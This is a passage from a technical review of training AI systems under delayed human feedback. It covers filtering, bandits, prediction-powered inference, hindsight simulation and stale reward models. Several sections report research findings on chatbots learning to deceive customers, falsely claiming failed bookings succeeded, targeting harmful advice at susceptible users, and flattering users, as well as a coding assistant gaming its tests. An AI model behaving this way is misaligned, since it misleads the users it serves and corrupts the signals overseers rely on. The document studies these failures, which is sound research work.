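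Larsen and colleagues point out that extrapolation is exact if the filter has processed no other measurements during the delay. They compared it with a method by Harold Alexander, which reduces the filter's variance at time $s$ as if the late measurement had already arrived and corrects the estimate later. In simulations of a motor with a noisy position sensor and an accurate but slow camera, extrapolation did better when the camera was very accurate, and Alexander's method did better when it was less accurate. During the delay, extrapolation needed about 1.1 times the computation of an ordinary filter. Re-running the filter needed no extra computation until the measurement arrived, but then required one filter step for each time step of the delay.

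Alexander's method requires the learner to know in advance how reliable the late measurement will be. The reliability of human ratings is hard to predict because the developers don't know how many maintainers will reply. Extrapolation needs the reliability only when the ratings arrive.

*Location Estimation using Delayed Measurements* (Bak, Larsen and colleagues, 1998) tested extrapolation on a small robotic vehicle. Its wheel sensors reported movement every 40 milliseconds, but its camera needed more than a second to process each picture of a marker on the wall. Ignoring the delay caused a significant error only in the direction of travel, as one would expect. The vehicle moved at up to 15 centimetres a second, so it could travel 18 centimetres in 1.2 seconds, while its distance from the wall stayed about the same. The researchers expected a much larger effect if the vehicle turned during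 the delay.

### Impatient Bandits: updating as each day arrives

Spotify's problem differs slightly because the slow measurement arrives in pieces. The reward for recommending a podcast is the number of the next 60 days on which the listener plays it, and one more day's outcome becomes visible each day. *Impatient Bandits* describes each podcast $a$ by a vector $\theta_a$ of 60 numbers, the average engagement on each day after a listener discovers it. It estimates a Gaussian prior for this vector, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, from past podcasts. One listener's record $y$ is $\theta_a$ plus noise with covariance $V$.

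If the first $\ell$ days of a listener's record are visible, the update for all 60 days is

$$A = \Sigma_{\cdot,1:\ell}\,\big(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell} + V_{1:\ell,1:\ell}\big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + A\,(y_{1:\ell} - \mu_{1:\ell}), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - A\,\Sigma_{1:\ell,\cdot}$$

This has the same form as the Kalman update, with a matrix $A$ as the gain. If shows with many listeners on day 5 have usually had many on day 50, a high count on day 5 raises the estimate for day 50. Each listener's activity is also correlated across days, so the algorithm uses only the part of each new day's data that the earlier days didn't predict.

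Thompson sampling then chooses the recommendations. For each listener, the algorithm draws one random vector per show from the current posterior, adds up each vector's 60 values and recommends the show with the highest total. A new show with a mediocre estimate but high uncertainty therefore still gets some recommendations.

Separating $\Sigma$ from $V$ protects against the surrogate paradox. $V$ describes how early and late engagement vary together among listeners to the same show, and $\Sigma$ describes how each show's average early and late engagement vary together across shows. If shows with unusually high engagement on day 2 tended to do badly later, $\Sigma$ would contain a negative covariance and the filter would lower its forecast for them. This works only if new shows follow the same pattern as past ones.

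### The value of progressive feedback

Zhang and colleagues use the *value of progressive feedback*, or VoPF, to measure the information that the incomplete records add about a show's average reward, beyond what the completed 60-day records provide. In the Gaussian model, $e^{-\text{VoPF}}$ is the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty with the incomplete records, divided by the standard deviation without them. Suppose no 60-day record is complete yet, the algorithm knows a show's early average almost exactly, and early and 60-day averages have a correlation of 0.8 across shows. This ratio is then $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$.

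With $K$ shows, the expected regret per listener on day $t$ is at most

$$e^{-\text{VoPF}(t)}\;\sigma_R\sqrt{\frac{2K\log K}{\sigma_R^2/\sigma_0^2 + n_t}}$$

plus a small rounding term. Here $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance of listeners' rewards for the same show, $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of the shows' average rewards, and $n_t$ is the number of listeners with complete records. Without the first factor, this is the bound for Thompson sampling that waits for complete records. In the example, incomplete records reduce the bound by 40%.

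The bound is too loose to predict the regret itself early on. With 200 shows and no complete records, the part after the first factor equals 46 prior standard deviations. Choosing shows at random would give an expected regret of less than 3 standard deviations, because the best of 200 shows is expected to be only that far above the average. The relative improvement is more informative. In simulations with 20 options and 25 days of feedback, the logarithm of the ratio between the two algorithms' regrets followed the VoPF closely over time.

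Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with real listening records for 200 podcasts released in early 2022, using a prior fitted to 200 podcasts from late 2021. With 10 days of data, the forecasts of 60-day engagement were fairly accurate. The algorithm's regret was only slightly higher than that of a hypothetical version that saw all 60 days immediately. A version that waited for complete records had far higher regret during the first 60 days. A third version used only whether listeners came back the next day, and its regret grew without slowing.

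A further simulation replaced one of 60 available shows every day, so a show left the catalogue at about the time its first complete records arrived. Over 340 days, the algorithm had less than half the regret of either alternative.

The fitted prior was essential. With a generic prior that treated the 60 days as unrelated, the algorithm did about as badly as the version that waited. A coding project with only a few past versions would have little data for fitting a prior.

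Spotify then tested the filter for two months on a shelf of podcast recommendations, in an experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. Both groups' systems ranked shows by the chance that a user would try them, multiplied by the expected number of active days afterwards. In the control group, the second number came only from records at least 60 days old, and shows without any got a fixed default. In the treatment group, it came from the filter. The changes per *impression*, meaning each time a recommendation appeared on a user's screen, were:

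| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shows tried for the first time | almost +30% | slight fall |
| Active days over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

Both groups received almost the same number of recommendations, so the gains came from choosing different shows and matching them to different people. For recent releases, active days rose by more than the number of shows tried, which means each newly tried show kept its listeners for at least 15% more days. Spotify has since put the method into general use.

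The live test is strong evidence for the filter, but it didn't include Thompson sampling. The tested system ranked shows by its best estimate and never recommended a show just to learn more about it. It could still learn about new shows because people discovered them elsewhere in the app. A coding assistant, by contrast, gets no data about a type of patch it never submits.

### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

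The Gaussian filter needs to know how large the errors are and how they are related. Prediction-powered inference, which Chen used to correct a surrogate index, avoids this by measuring the errors directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a small set of $n$ cases with true outcomes $Y_i$ and a much larger set of $N$ cases without them. A predictor $f$ gives a value for every case in both sets. The estimate of the average outcome is

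$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the predictor's average error on the cases people have checked. The variance is $\sigma^2_f/N + \sigma^2_{f-Y}/n$. If the predictor were always 24 points too high, the correction would remove the error completely, because $f-Y$ would not vary.

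Suppose 60% of 2,000 unreviewed patches pass the tests. Among another 200 patches that maintainers have reviewed, 62% pass and 37% get merged. The estimated merge rate is $60 - (62 - 37) = 35\%$. Using the tests alone would give an estimate of 60%, and using the reviews alone would give 37%.

Whether this improves on the reviews alone depends on how well individual test results predict verdicts. Suppose that in the long run 34% of patches pass and get merged, 26% pass but don't get merged, and 2% fail but get merged. Then the standard error is 3.4 percentage points for 200 reviews alone and 3.5 for the combined estimate, so adding the tests makes the estimate slightly less precise.

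*PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by the weight $\lambda$ that also appears in Chen's formula. The variance is lowest at

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

For these patches $\lambda$ is 0.47 and the standard error falls to 2.9 points, as if the developers had 268 reviews instead of 200. The gain is useful but modest, and 2,000 more test results would add little to it. *PPI++* estimates $\lambda$ from the data, which is unreliable if there are very few reviews. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, with normally distributed data, the predictions help only if their correlation with the outcome exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.71 for $n = 4$ labels.

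The predictor must also be trained on different labels from those used to correct it, because it will seem more accurate on cases it was trained on than it is on new ones. Song and colleagues demonstrated this on 46,418 housing-price records. They trained a predictor on 1,000 outside records plus the 1,000 labelled records they later used for the correction. For three of the four quantities they estimated, the 90% confidence intervals then contained the true value only about half the time. The same thing would happen if developers trained a reward model on maintainers' verdicts and used those verdicts to check it. One remedy is to split the verdicts into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others.

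### Which labels arrive

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic formula assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Late verdicts often break this assumption. Suppose half of the assistant's patches are short and half are long. Maintainers would merge 50% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, so the true merge rate is 35%. So far they have reviewed 90% of the short patches but only 30% of the long ones, and the predictor gives every patch a 60% chance of being merged.

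Three-quarters of the reviewed patches are short, so the predictor's average error on the reviewed patches is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 40 = 17.5$ points. The corrected estimate is therefore 42.5%, the same wrong value obtained from the reviews alone.

A *doubly robust* estimator also uses the probability $\pi(X)$ that a case has a label by now:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_{\text{all}}}\sum_i f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n_{\text{all}}}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{Y_i - f(X_i)}{\pi(X_i)}$$

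Each short patch with a verdict now counts $1/0.9$ times and each long one $1/0.3$ times. The average error becomes 25 points and the estimate becomes 35%, the correct value. The estimate would also be correct if the developers had the wrong probabilities but a predictor that was right on average for each length, because the errors would then average zero. So only one of the two models has to be correct. *Double/debiased machine learning of quantile treatment effects on long-term outcomes* (2026) applies the same principle to clinical trials where patients' long-term results are missing. It estimates effects on quantiles instead of the average, which could show that a treatment improves typical results but makes the worst ones worse.

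Neither model helps if every case of some type is still waiting for a label, because $\pi$ is then zero. The estimator also fails if a label's arrival depends on the verdict, for instance if rejections come faster than approvals. Song and colleagues tested this by making expensive houses up to ten times as likely to have a label. Every method they tried was biased, including the one that used only the labels. Delays of this kind require a model of censoring.

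*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies websites that rank language models by asking people to compare two answers. These sites often choose the pairs based on earlier results, for example to separate models that are close together. The proposed method combines the human comparisons with an automated judge's predictions, and weights each comparison by the inverse of the probability that the site would choose that pair at that moment. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision.

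They also prove that unless the judge is perfect, the site must keep choosing some pairs at random, because otherwise it can't detect that the judge is wrong about a pair people no longer compare. If a coding project sends risky patches to reviewers with probability 0.5 and all others with probability 0.05, it should weight the verdicts by 2 and 20 respectively. It should record the probability when it makes each choice, because the rule may have changed two weeks later.

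### When people are the measuring instrument

These estimators work for human evaluations as long as the ratings behave like measurements with stable, independent errors. Unlike a camera's scale, a maintainer's standard for acceptable code might change during an experiment. If quality and standards both rise by half a point, the ratings stay the same, and a Kalman filter will estimate that the assistant has not improved. More ratings of new patches can't separate the two changes. The developers could separate them by asking maintainers to rate some old patches again without saying that they are old, since the quality of those patches cannot have changed.

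Human errors can also be correlated with each other and with the fast signal. In the example with 100 scores and four ratings, the ratings reduced the variance from 0.22 to 0.12 because their errors were independent of the checker's bias. If the maintainers instead see the checker's scores first and fully adopt its bias, the variance stays at 0.22, but the developers will still calculate 0.12. Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this, because it treats the human judgement as the truth and corrects the predictions towards it. The simplest precaution is to hide the fast signal from the raters.

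The most serious difference is that the assistant can learn to raise the fast signal, as it does when it special-cases the tests. Spotify's algorithm chose among podcasts but didn't make them, so its choices left the link between early and late listening largely intact.

Suppose such training raises the average score from 0 to 2 but quality only from 0 to 0.5. With the original variances, the scores alone give a quality estimate of 1.55. Adding four ratings that average 0.5 lowers the estimate only to 1.05, about twice the true value, because a bias as large as 1.5 is very unlikely under the original variance. If the developers raise the variance of the bias from 0.25 to 2.25 after training, the same scores and ratings give an estimate of 0.53.

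Prediction-powered inference needs no such assumption about the size of the bias, but it needs ratings of patches from the new version. Even with those ratings, the developers may be slow to notice the change. Under the original assumptions, a gap of 1.5 points between the scores and four ratings would occur by chance in about 4% of versions, so a team that releases a version weekly should expect about two false alarms a year.

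## Judging an action at once or after its results are known

People may judge an action differently, and perhaps better, once they know how it turned out. *Hindsight feedback* is an evaluation given after seeing the results. The estimators in the previous section treat evaluations as measuring the same quantity whenever they arrive, so they don't account for this difference.

A late evaluation isn't necessarily hindsight feedback. The maintainers' verdict on day 14 still involves a prediction, and so does a customer's rating of a shopping chatbot given before the parcel arrives.

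### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define both kinds of evaluation mathematically. Let $z$ be a person's state of mind after talking to an AI system, and $s$ the state of the world, such as the features that a television really has. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility the person can expect from acting on $z$ in world $s$. Then

$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

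Foresight value averages over $b$, the person's beliefs about the world, which the conversation may have shaped, while hindsight value averages over $P^W$, an estimate of the world that doesn't depend on what the system told the person. Both values depend on $z$ through what the person does, but foresight value also depends on it through what the person expects to get.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with an 8K screen. The chatbot can see the specifications of three televisions, but the customer can't. None of them has 8K, but the chatbot says that two do. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and leaving without one 0. A customer who is 90% sure that the claim is true will buy, with a foresight value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and a hindsight value of −1. If the chatbot answered honestly, the customer would leave without a television, and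 both values would be 0. The false answer therefore has a higher foresight value than the honest one, but a lower hindsight value.

### Why immediate ratings can reward false promises

Liang and colleagues' argument against immediate ratings rests on four premises:

1. The value of advice depends on what happens after the person acts on it.
2. Someone who rates the advice immediately hasn't seen what happens, so the rating reflects what they expect.
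3. The advice influences those expectations.
4. Training makes a system more likely to give answers that earn high ratings.

Training on immediate ratings will therefore favour answers that raise expectations, whether or not the answers are true. For example, the chatbot can make a customer believe that a television has an 8K screen when it doesn't. Without the third premise, customers' mistakes would not depend on what the chatbot said, so training could not raise ratings by misleading them.

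The premises don't always hold. The first is false for a joke, whose value lies in hearing it. The third is weak if the specifications are on the customer's screen. The fourth requires the system to give some misleading answers before training, since training can only strengthen behavior the system already shows. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states a similar condition for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It proves that sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are more common among a model's highest-rated answers than among its answers in general.

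In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. One chatbot had a booking tool that failed, but users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training on those ratings, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would discover the lie later, but the training used only ratings from within the conversation. In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the chatbot learned to recognise those users and give harmful advice mainly to them.

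The coding assistant could do something similar in its pull request descriptions. If maintainers approve more patches when the assistant promises that every edge case works, training on their approvals will encourage that promise.

### Training with simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues propose *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS) as a remedy. A language model simulates what the person would do after the conversation and what would happen next. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before judging the advice, so nobody has to wait for the real one.

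The researchers tested RLHS on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes, so no human judgements went into the training. For each setting, they collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training and 1,000 for validation.

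A scale from −1 to 1 measures how well customers really did. Buying something without the required feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when $1,438 would have been enough scores 0.77.

With immediate feedback, the evaluator was given only the conversation. With *partial hindsight*, it was also told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and with *oracle hindsight* it was given all the outcome information. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction ratings converted to the same scale as utility. PPO trains the chatbot against a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

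| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings were almost perfect, but customers would have done better to buy nothing. Partial hindsight made utility positive, but at 0.18 it was only a little better than buying nothing. With oracle hindsight, satisfaction and utility were aligned. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

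Partial hindsight still allows some deception because it can correct only the mistakes that the outcome reveals. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The purchase met the rack requirement and scored 0.81, and the evaluator had no way of knowing about the cheaper model.

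Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with help from a Llama-3-8B chatbot, using answers generated in advance. Half used a version trained with immediate feedback and half a version trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

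| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good before the result was known, so a developer who compared them on immediate ratings would have missed a large difference. Immediate ratings were correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight but not for the other one, which fits the idea that training on a rating makes it less informative. Because the purchases were imaginary and a typical session lasted five minutes, the study shows the benefit of knowing the result but not the drawbacks of waiting for it.

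Training Llama-3-8B only on shopping also changed its behaviour on other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, its average accuracy on tasks involving invented information was 44% before training, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight training. It refused 62% of requests for private information before training, 58% after immediate feedback and 71% after hindsight training. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, its question-answering accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight training. The hindsight-trained model also did better than the one trained on immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some other differences, including those on sycophancy, were small.

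### User approval in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

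*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI decided to release it. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

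This episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It is clearer evidence against relying on immediate approval to decide whether a model is ready for release. User feedback after the release, though, was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had since changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of either.

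Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the effect of training on approval more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, as about one in a thousand did. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and too much weight on hearts led to replies that ended with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

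Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Because of the surrogate paradox, this correlation across users doesn't show that a model which earns more hearts will keep more users. A model can also keep users without helping them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or writing a personal message that the user sent unchanged, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average when the conversation showed that a user had already acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, but it was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs.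 Delaying the rating would help in the first case but probably not in the second, because people who still believe something false have no bad result to report. These findings are correlations, and users chose which conversations to rate.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. The sycophantic group consistently found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, but were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, but users' opinions of the chatbot would not have revealed it even after three weeks, so the researchers had to ask about social satisfaction directly. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people chose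 the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three.

Two other experiments found that immediate reactions can be misleading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood more than an AI designed to avoid one. That benefit shrank over a month, and users' psychosocial health did not improve.

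People don't reward agreement everywhere, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to examine three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. The main exception was for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement by 23.4 points and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Quick judgements therefore seem most suspect when people are judging answers about their own conduct.

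Immediate feedback can also contain information that only the user has. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without users' comments. The models fixed the problems significantly more often with the comments. A user usually knows at once whether an answer addresses the question, even if they don't yet know whether it is good advice.

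### The case against waiting

People who know the outcome of a decision tend to judge the decision by it, even when the outcome was a matter of luck, a tendency called *outcome bias*. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment, this time with 692 people. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He had the operation in every version, but some participants learned that it succeeded and others that it failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.75 points.

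The experiment used a single scenario, but the bias also appears in other areas. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found the bias in all four of its dilemmas about parents' decisions, though the size of the bias varied.

Outcome bias is unfair to a surgeon judged on one operation, but it may do less harm to a system that learns from thousands of cases. Good and bad luck average out over many cases, and the system has to learn which actions usually lead to good results. In the operation example, ratings differed by 1.1 points depending on whether an 8% risk came true, which adds a variance of about 0.09. Ratings from people who saw the same outcome already had a variance of between 0.7 and 2.2.

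The harm is greater if there are few ratings, or if people punish failures more than they reward successes. That imbalance would teach a system to avoid worthwhile risks, and more ratings would not correct it. Aiyer and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people rate this way, because nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome. Developers could check their own evaluators with a test described in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*. People rate ten decisions, then rate them again a week later with different outcomes.

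People may also forget their reasoning while they wait for results. A maintainer judging an autumn patch the following spring may not remember why a shortcut seemed acceptable. The developers can show the maintainer the original patch and discussion, but these may leave out some of the reasons. Other changes can also affect the result. If a release containing ten patches crashes, the maintainers may blame the wrong one. These mistakes only add noise if they affect every type of patch equally, but they bias the feedback if maintainers are quicker to suspect AI-written patches.

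The most serious drawback of waiting for results is that people may act on bad advice before anyone has judged it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. If a developer waits weeks for their ratings, its AI will give the same advice to many others in the meantime. The ratings may also be incomplete. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so. If the worst-affected users are the least likely to respond, late ratings will make the advice look better than it was.

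### Simulated outcomes as a substitute

Simulation avoids the wait, and nobody has to suffer a bad outcome for the system to learn from it. The simulator may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot then can't improve the forecast by making false claims, so it has no incentive to make them. They also tested a weaker simulator, replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the much smaller Llama-2-7B. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

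This reply addresses the worry about deception but not the one about error. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand of television never breaks. The chatbot can't make that prediction worse, but training will still teach it to recommend the brand, because those recommendations lead to the best simulated outcomes. Some customers will end up with broken televisions even though the chatbot never lied to them.

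The shopping tests were also easy to simulate, because a product's listed features determine whether it meets a requirement. No such list exists for the effects of leaving a job or rewriting 2,000 lines of code. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages may need a more elaborate simulation.

Their theoretical result illustrates the difficulty. If an evaluator sees the first $N$ steps after the advice, the error in comparing two policies is at most

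$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If each step is a day and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit halves with every additional 69 days. But it covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that the steps the evaluator sees are correct. A longer simulation reduces that error and gives the simulator more opportunities to go wrong.

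The simulated evaluator may also differ from real people. Liang and colleagues separately asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, an evaluator that agreed with the majority just 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching all of them.

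An accurate simulator may become less accurate as the system it trains changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) studied a model that proposes changes to how other models train, with a second model predicting how well each change will work. Early on, a fixed predictor gave about as good feedback as one the researchers kept updating, but it became less reliable as the proposing model changed. A simulator for the coding assistant would probably also need updates, based on bug reports from real releases, so the developers would still have to wait for some real outcomes.

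## Training language models while human judgements lag behind

Liang and colleagues' simulator predicts what will happen after someone takes an AI system's advice. Developers of language models more often use a reward model to predict how an evaluator would judge a response, so that no training step has to wait for a person. But the reward model still depends on people's judgements of responses from an earlier version of the language model, and these judgements become less relevant as training changes the language model.

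### A reward model in place of an absent evaluator

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach to train agents for simulated robots and Atari games. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acted and adjusted its policy to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of the agent's recent behaviour.
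3. The reward model learned from all the comparisons that had arrived so far.

A comparison could therefore arrive after the agent had changed. It affected the policy only indirectly, by improving the reward model that scored the agent's later behavior.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and took 3 to 5 seconds for a typical comparison. With 700 comparisons, the agent nearly matched one that learned from the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours of work. Human labels sometimes worked less well than simulated ones. The researchers suspected this was partly because contractors worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

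The timing of the labels also mattered. In one test where all the labels came from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A program that knew the game's score supplied these labels, so human error can't explain the failure. The reward model was trained only on the agent's early play and had learned only part of what mattered.

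In the main experiments, labelling therefore continued throughout training, at a decreasing rate. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also collects ratings more often at first. It collects them only for the agent's 50 most recent attempts, so new labels always apply to nearly current behaviour.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure for training language models with human feedback. Developers first train the model to imitate example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which is better and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. If the reward model stays fixed during this last stage, the procedure resembles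 the one that failed on Pong.

### How stale a late verdict is

Suppose the coding assistant's developers release a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, every 5 hours. In the 14 days before a verdict arrives, they release $14 \times 24 / 5 \approx 67$ checkpoints. At 20 pull requests a day, each checkpoint submits about four, which would be too few to train it on its own results even if the verdicts were immediate.

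The number of checkpoints is only a rough measure of staleness, because some updates change a model much more than others. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, express the difference between the current parameters $\theta_t$ and the parameters $\phi_t$ that produced the data as the sum of the updates in between:

$$\theta_t - \phi_t = \sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1} \eta_j u_j$$

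Here $k$ is the lag, measured in updates, $\eta_j$ is the learning rate, and $u_j$ is the direction of update $j$. Sixty-seven small updates in varying directions may change the assistant less than five large ones in the same direction.

One problem with training the assistant directly on late verdicts is that they judge patches from an older version. Suppose half of that version's patches were rewrites and the current version writes almost none. Many of the rejections then penalise rewrites the assistant has mostly stopped producing, and no verdict covers what it produces instead.

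A reward model can score the current patches, but it may be wrong about them. Suppose maintainers prefer longer patches up to about 100 lines, because they are more complete, but dislike patches longer than that. If nearly all the labelled patches are shorter than 100 lines, a simple reward model will learn that longer is better. Training will then push the assistant towards 400-line patches, and the reward model's scores will rise while maintainers' approval falls.

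Ackermann and colleagues show that more labels on the old version's responses may not correct this. If the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, it will fit them best where most of the labels are. Even unlimited labels on the old version's responses would then produce a worse reward model for the current version than labels on the current version's responses. A more flexible reward model would reduce this problem, but it would still need some examples of long patches.

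### Refreshing the labels

Labelling new responses from the current model addresses both errors. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured the benefit of doing this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. In the offline version, every labelled response came from the original model. An online version updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. The most efficient version also selected which responses to compare, by choosing the pair for which the predictions of 100 variants of the reward model's final layers varied most.

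This version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, but that figure is an extrapolation well beyond their data. The online method's performance collapsed after a while unless a small positive constant was added to every reinforcement signal.

In this experiment, another reward model stood in for human evaluators, providing immediate feedback and also scoring the results. With slow evaluators, the most efficient method would lose much of its advantage. Twenty thousand comparisons in batches of 64 take about 312 rounds. If each round took 14 days and had to finish before the next began, training would take 12 years. The offline version could collect all 200,000 labels in one 14-day wait, given enough evaluators.

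Larger batches are a compromise. Asghari and colleagues also tested retraining after every 25,600 comparisons, which did much better than offline training. Collecting 200,000 comparisons this way would take eight rounds, or 16 weeks if each round involved a 14-day wait. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models as systems that have used repeated rounds of labelling and training.

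### Getting more out of old labels

Developers who can't get new labels in time can limit how far the model moves from the version that people judged. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score $\hat r$:

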